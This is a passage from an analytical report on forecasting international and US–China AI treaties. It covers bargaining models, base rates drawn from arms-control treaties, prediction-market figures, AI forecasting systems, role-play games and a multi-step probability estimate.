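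Modellers keep the number of parties small by treating blocs as single parties. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita note that their model normally applies to individual actors, so they described their Paris forecast, which used blocs, as a feasibility test. In AI, a single score for the EU would hide the fact that the Netherlands has more power than most other members because of its control over chipmaking machines. A single score for developing countries would combine Malaysia, which hosts data centres and trades servers with China, with states that have almost no compute. A forecast may get a bloc's average position right even though half the bloc's members would refuse to sign an agreement at that position.

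Splitting up the blocs creates a different problem when states are very unequal. Suppose the United States is at 10 and China at 40, each with an influence of 100, and 150 small states are at 80, all with equal salience. If each small state has an influence of 2, together they outweigh the two leaders and the forecast is 58, close to a cap on training. If each has an influence of 0.5, the forecast is 40, a duty to report. The forecast therefore depends on distinctions that no expert can make, such as whether Malawi's influence over American AI policy is 2 or 0.5 on a scale of 100.

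The influence scores for Paris were also guesses, though they drew on practitioners' estimates. Stokman and Thomson gave the Alliance of Small Island States a score of 50, half that of the United States or China and only 10 below India's. That may fairly reflect the islands' moral authority at a UN climate conference, but it would be a poor measure of what they could withhold, which may matter more in an AI agreement.

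The scales can also mislead. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita require every party to like an option less the further it is from the party's position. Preferences about limits on AI can break this rule. A government that fears a breakout might accept either a cap with foreign inspectors (80 on the scale) or no cap at all (0), but refuse a cap that each government checks for itself (60), since its rival could cheat. No single position on the scale describes that government. If an analyst put it at 40, halfway between the two options it would accept, the model would treat the cap it refuses as the one it likes most of the three.

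### Refusing, leaving and cheating

The most serious limit is that both models forecast a single decision that binds everyone. That suits the European Union, whose members have to apply a law once it passes, but states can refuse to join a treaty, leave it or break it.

In the AI example, the United States is at 10 and the forecast is 40. If it refuses to sign, the weighted average of the other four parties is 60, which is a cap on training. The agreement would then be stricter but would cover only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The United States might like this result best, since its rivals would be under a cap and it would not. The scale can't represent that preference, because it uses one number for both the rule a government wants for itself and the rule it wants for others. A free-rider wants those rules to differ, so the models leave out the main reason agreements fail.

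The Exchange Model is a partial substitute because it identifies parties that lose from other parties' trades. Before Paris, it identified China, Brazil and a small group that includes Switzerland and South Korea as the parties with the largest net losses. All of them are still members. The United States was not on the list, but it has left twice because it elected a president with a different position, and the model does not account for elections.

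The models also leave out cheating. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita say that they predict promises, not how far governments will carry them out. This matters a good deal for climate finance, and more for a limit on training, because of the danger of a breakout. The four scores would be the same however large the leader's head start was, and however quickly cheating had to be detected to deter it.

Håkon Sælen, a member of the Paris team, told Pashley that the models cannot capture shifts of mood during a negotiation. An AI agreement may depend on such a shift. A serious accident could change a government's position and salience within days, which would make all the earlier scores out of date.

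The models would suit a narrow negotiation between Washington and Beijing much better than a UN treaty. On the incident channel, for example, both governments have already agreed to take part and still have to decide what should trigger an alert. An analyst could put the options on one line, from only the worst accidents to any serious security breach, and score a dozen officials on each side instead of two governments. The software can also search for proposals that a party could make but would probably overlook. A search on the Paris climate talks found that the EU and the countries near its position could have moved the expected outcome on loss and damage 10 points their way, though nobody tested whether this would have worked.

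Even then, the forecaster would need to know how flexible Chinese officials are, which outsiders can seldom observe. The result would also show only where the two sides would compromise if they reached an agreement. The forecaster would need another method to estimate the chance that they reach one.

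## Base rates, expert judgement and AI forecasters

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an agreement is to count how often similar talks have produced one. Forecasters call the similar cases a reference class, and the hard part is deciding which cases belong in it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If 7 of 10 comparable talks led to a signed treaty within four years, a forecaster would start at 70% and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the current case.

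### Ten treaties and three reference classes

The table lists ten arms-control treaties. "First talks" means the year governments began negotiating or one of them proposed a draft. The choice of year is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Treaty | First talks | Signed | In force | Years from first talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
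| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 6 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1993 | 1997 | 25 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 7 |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | 1996 | – | Not in force after 32 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | 3 |
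| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 3 |
| New START (successor to START I) | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 |

Three of these treaties, the non-proliferation treaty and the biological and chemical conventions, deal with dual-use technology, which, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. Six of the ten are binding and provide for inspections: the non-proliferation, chemical, intermediate-range and test-ban treaties and the two START treaties. The medians below count the test ban as slower than all the others.

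| Reference class | Treaties | Median years to signature | Median years to force | Signed within four years | In force within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Dual-use technology | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Binding, with inspections | 6 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 3 | 1 |

A forecaster estimating whether a treaty begun in 2026 will be in force by the end of 2030 could therefore start from 40%, 17% or zero. The zero comes from only three cases, so it does not show that the event is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to each count, which changes the figures to 42%, 25% and 20%. The rule pulls every small sample towards 50%, whatever the subject, so the higher figures do not reflect any new evidence about AI.

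A cap on training with foreign inspectors would belong to both of the smaller classes. The only treaties in both are the non-proliferation treaty, which took 5 years, and the chemical convention, which took 25, or 13 if counted from the American draft of 1984.

The quickest treaties were easier cases. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START involved only Washington and Moscow. The mine and cluster-munitions treaties had many members, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Wan, Tefera and colleagues explain in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the states behind the cluster-munitions treaty agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state could block the text. An AI treaty on the same terms could be just as quick, but with the owners of most of the world's compute outside it.

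A deal between the United States and China would look more like New START. But New START took only a year to negotiate, partly because it replaced START I, under which the United States and Russia had already carried out inspections for 15 years. The United States and China have no earlier inspection treaty to build on.

### Failed talks

The table includes only talks that produced a treaty, which makes success look far too likely. It leaves out, for example, the talks on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 after years of negotiation. Even a signed treaty can fail. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. Talks that fail before signing are harder to count because they leave no treaty. If two sets of talks failed for each one that produced a treaty,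 the share signed within four years would fall from 70% to 23%, and the share in force from 40% to 13%.

Wan and colleagues used a much larger sample, the 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the agreements by how members check compliance:

- an independent body can verify what states report
- states report on themselves and nobody verifies it
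- states can raise concerns with each other
- there is no oversight at all

The last group was the largest, at nearly 40%. The US-China incident channel would probably belong with the agreements that let states raise concerns. The researchers sorted the agreements during a two-day event, so the categories are probably rough, but a few misclassified agreements would hardly change the result.

The timing of the agreements matters more to a forecaster. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. If such agreements occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one new one in the next four years is over 99% at the 1990s rate and about 30% at the rate since 2000. Both figures cover every kind of weapon and every group of countries. Wan and colleagues think verification depends on rivals trusting each other while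 both feel highly vulnerable, a condition that held in the late Cold War and has since disappeared. If they are right, the lower rate is the better guide.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

A forecaster also has to estimate whether members would keep their promises. States comply with most treaties most of the time, and some scholars in the 1990s concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. Because governments select what goes into a treaty, the compliance record is a biased sample of the promises they could have made.

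Suppose governments sign 100 treaties. Eighty ask for little more than the members would have done anyway, and members comply with 98% of them. The other 20 demand real change, and members comply with half. The overall compliance rate is 88%, but a forecaster who applied it to a cap on AI training would be far too confident, because such a cap would demand real change. Even 50% may be too high, since governments presumably avoided signing the most demanding treaties.

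Negotiators could easily write an AI treaty that everyone obeys. If the largest planned training run used 10^27 operations, a cap of 10^28 would get perfect compliance. The cap would restrain developers only once their plans reached it, so earlier compliance would be a poor guide to how governments would act then.

The scholars whom Downs and his colleagues criticised answered that states mostly break treaties because the rules are unclear or because they lack the means to carry them out. That may well be true of the smaller members of an AI agreement. A customs service could miss smuggled chips without intending to cheat, and training its officers would help more than sanctions. The United States and China have the means to comply, so the selection problem matters more in their case.

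### Treaty time and AI time

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The best public models complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours.

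The median treaty in the table took three years to reach signature. If the trend held, the length of tasks would double ten times in that period, growing about 1,000-fold from 27 hours to roughly 13 years of full-time work. The trend cannot be trusted that far ahead. But even if the doubling time slowed to a year, tasks would be eight times longer by signature and about 45 times longer after 5.5 years, the median time to entry into force. If negotiators fixed a threshold at their first meeting, the treaty would regulate systems that were long out of date.

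Treaties can move faster when leaders want them to. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 with little result. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, their negotiators in Moscow finished a partial ban in under two weeks. The years in the table therefore reflect political will as much as the difficulty of drafting. Rapid AI progress could strengthen that will, or weaken it by persuading a government that it was about to win.

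### What the crowd expects

Experts often give their forecasts in words. Days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. The two leaders then agreed on the incident channel, so the judgement held up. But readers cannot score the forecast, because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%.

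Metaculus is a website that combines numerical forecasts from many volunteers. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. A separate question covers whether the two countries will have signed one. The table shows how the forecasts changed.

| Question and date | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, December 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
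| Party to a treaty, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty, October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Signed a treaty, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty, October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| "US-China AI Treaty", June 2026 | 12% | 36% | 45% |

Metaculus lists the June figures among the related forecasts for *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*, under a short title that most likely refers to the signature question. If so, the forecast chance of a signed treaty by 2030 fell from 26% to 12% in eight months, despite the Beijing summit in May. The shorter time left before the deadline would explain a drop to only about 23%. If the June figure instead refers to being party to a treaty, the forecast fell from 16% to 12%, which is roughly what the passing of time would produce. These forecasts predate the Washington and Shenzhen meetings.

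The crowd was also small enough that a few newcomers could have moved the result. Only 31 people had answered the June question, and 26 had answered the signature question in October 2025.

A state becomes party to a treaty by ratifying it, so dividing the 16% forecast for becoming party by the 26% forecast for signing gives the crowd's implied chance, about 62%, that a treaty signed by 2030 would also be ratified in time. That looks high given the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, though different people may have answered the two questions.

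### How the wording decides what counts

Under the broadest definition, the United States and China already have an AI agreement, because the incident channel that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported is a commitment between governments about AI risks. Narrower questions get much lower probabilities.

| What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Any US–China commitment on AI risks | Already happened |
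| An international agency overseeing transformative AI, before 2030 | 47% |
| A treaty that controls or monitors AI development, signed by both, by 2030 | 12% |
| A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | 9% |
| A US–China treaty limiting AGI, signed before 2030 | 5% |

All the percentages come from Metaculus in June 2026. The 47% and the 12% can be consistent because an agency could exist without both leading powers or without binding authority. Almost any row could support a truthful headline that forecasters expect an "AI agreement".

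Small details in a forecasting question's rules can matter as much as its headline. Mantic, a site that copies questions from the prediction market Manifold, has one on whether official US–China talks will produce a shared safety benchmark. The joint text must name a specific benchmark or framework, so a vague promise to cooperate on safety would not count. Most of what the two governments announced in 2026 would not meet this requirement.

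Traders in Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance at 23% by the end of 2033. The moratorium must have serious enforcement, and voluntary guidelines do not count. Extending the 5% forecast above to the same date at a constant yearly rate gives about 10%. Manifold's figure may be higher partly because a moratorium could take a form other than a US–China treaty, but it deserves little weight because the market is tiny and uses play money.

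### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. Metaculus (2026) has run tournaments for two years comparing AI systems with each other and with people. The strongest systems combine a leading model with software that guides it through lengthy research. In a mid-2026 blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten judged the best systems and the best people too close to separate, with people perhaps slightly ahead outside finance.

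People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and an AI system called Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen had dropped to 40th. The spring cup had about fifty questions, so luck could have affected the rankings a lot. The models have improved since then, so AI systems have probably gained on human forecasters.

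The questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about frequent, near-term events, such as elections or military strikes. A treaty between rivals on a new technology is rare and may be years away, so tournament scores hardly test skill at forecasting one. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. That difference is tiny compared with the 0.36 a forecaster gets for giving 60% to the wrong candidate in an election.

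There are also too few past cases to settle the matter. To be reasonably confident that an event's true chance was below 5%, a tester would need about 59 similar cases in which it never happened, and superpowers have held fewer negotiations than that over AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are campaigning for such a treaty, admitted that rejecting the answer was "a bad look" but suspected that these systems are not good at this kind of question. He also noted that AI specialists had previously beaten top general forecasters at predicting AI progress. That record gives his doubts limited support, because knowing how fast models improve does not help much in predicting how the Senate would vote.

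The agreement between the two answers is also weaker evidence than it appears, since both systems probably use similar models and many of the same web pages. Still, allowing for the extra requirement of cryptographic enforcement, the answers are not far from the crowd's 5% for a treaty limiting AGI. A forecaster could get more from these systems by asking about nearer steps, such as whether the two governments will publish a threshold for incident alerts by next summer. The outcomes would be known within months and would help the forecaster judge how far to trust the systems on this kind of diplomacy.

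### What role-play can show

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. In this role-play exercise, people take the parts of governments and companies and negotiate as events unfold.

In the first structured version, two teams played states and two played technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among technologies. A facilitator then revealed all the choices at once and decided what happened. Teams had a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affected whether their actions succeeded.

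International agreements and challenges to them emerged repeatedly, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. These patterns resemble what the theory of breakout predicts, but they are not independent evidence for it. The game's designers wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks, and the lessons come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators who had also decided the outcomes of players' moves. Players do not face an election or have to persuade the Senate. The game also included only two states, so it could not show whether countries with little compute would join an agreement.

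The share of role-play games that end in agreement would be a poor estimate of the chance of a real agreement. Role-play is better for finding problems that a forecaster had not thought of, such as a company that keeps training models after its government has signed.

Researchers could also run experiments by changing one rule of the game, such as whether inspectors exist, and comparing the results. They would need many games, because with 43 split into two groups they could just about distinguish an agreement rate of 50% from one of 80%, but not from one of 60%.

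### A forecast in five steps

A forecaster can also divide an event into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Take the chance that, by the end of 2035, the United States and China are both bound by a limit on AI training with inspections, and that the other states with chip factories or large data centres have joined. The percentages here are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

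1. Talks continue until the two sides are negotiating over limits: 70%. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but a later leader could drop the dialogue.
2. They agree on a limit: 25%. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026).
3. They accept inspections: 40%. Both would have to expose commercial and military secrets.
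4. Both ratify: 50%. The Senate is the main obstacle.
5. The other states join: 80%. Most of them depend on one or both leaders for trade or security.

Multiplying these estimates gives 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 2.8%. Modest changes to each one produce very different answers. With 50%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 70%, the result is 0.4%, and with 85%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, it is 13%.

Splitting an event into a long chain of stages can make it look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and each stage he survived had made the next more likely, which Silver's estimate did not take into account.

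The same could happen with an AI agreement, because good relations between Washington and Beijing would help at every step. Suppose there is a 20% chance of good relations and an 80% chance of continued rivalry. In the table, the average chance of each step is the same as before, but the chances differ between these two cases.

| Step | Average | Good relations | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks reach limits | 70% | 90% | 65% |
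| Agree on a limit | 25% | 65% | 15% |
| Accept inspections | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Ratify | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Others join | 80% | 92% | 77% |
| All five | 2.8% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

Weighting the last two columns by 20% and 80% gives 8.5%, three times the original answer. More than nine-tenths of that 8.5% comes from the case where relations are good, so a forecaster would learn more from asking whether relations are improving than from refining the estimate for any one step.

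Success at one step can also make another less likely. Governments may agree on a limit because nobody has asked them to accept inspections yet. If that cut the chance of inspections from 40% to 20%, the simple product would fall to 1.4%. The selection problem makes this quite likely, since the texts that are easiest to agree on demand the least.

A serious incident, such as an AI system causing mass casualties, could change relations quickly. If there is a 30% chance of one before 2035, and it would raise the chance of good relations to 50%, then the chance of good relations without an incident must be about 7% for the overall chance to stay at 20%. The forecast chance of an agreement is then 20% with an incident and 3.6% without one. But if each government blamed the other, an incident might cut the chance of good relations to 2%, and the forecast would be 1.7%, below the 3.6% without one.

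Bristol AI Safety Centre asked whether, once alarm about AI became widespread, governments would have time to conclude an agreement that could still reduce the risk of extinction. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention by September requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt one on reactor safety until 1994. An AI incident in 2033 could therefore lead to a stronger alert system by 2035, but inspections of training runs would probably come too late to count in this forecast.
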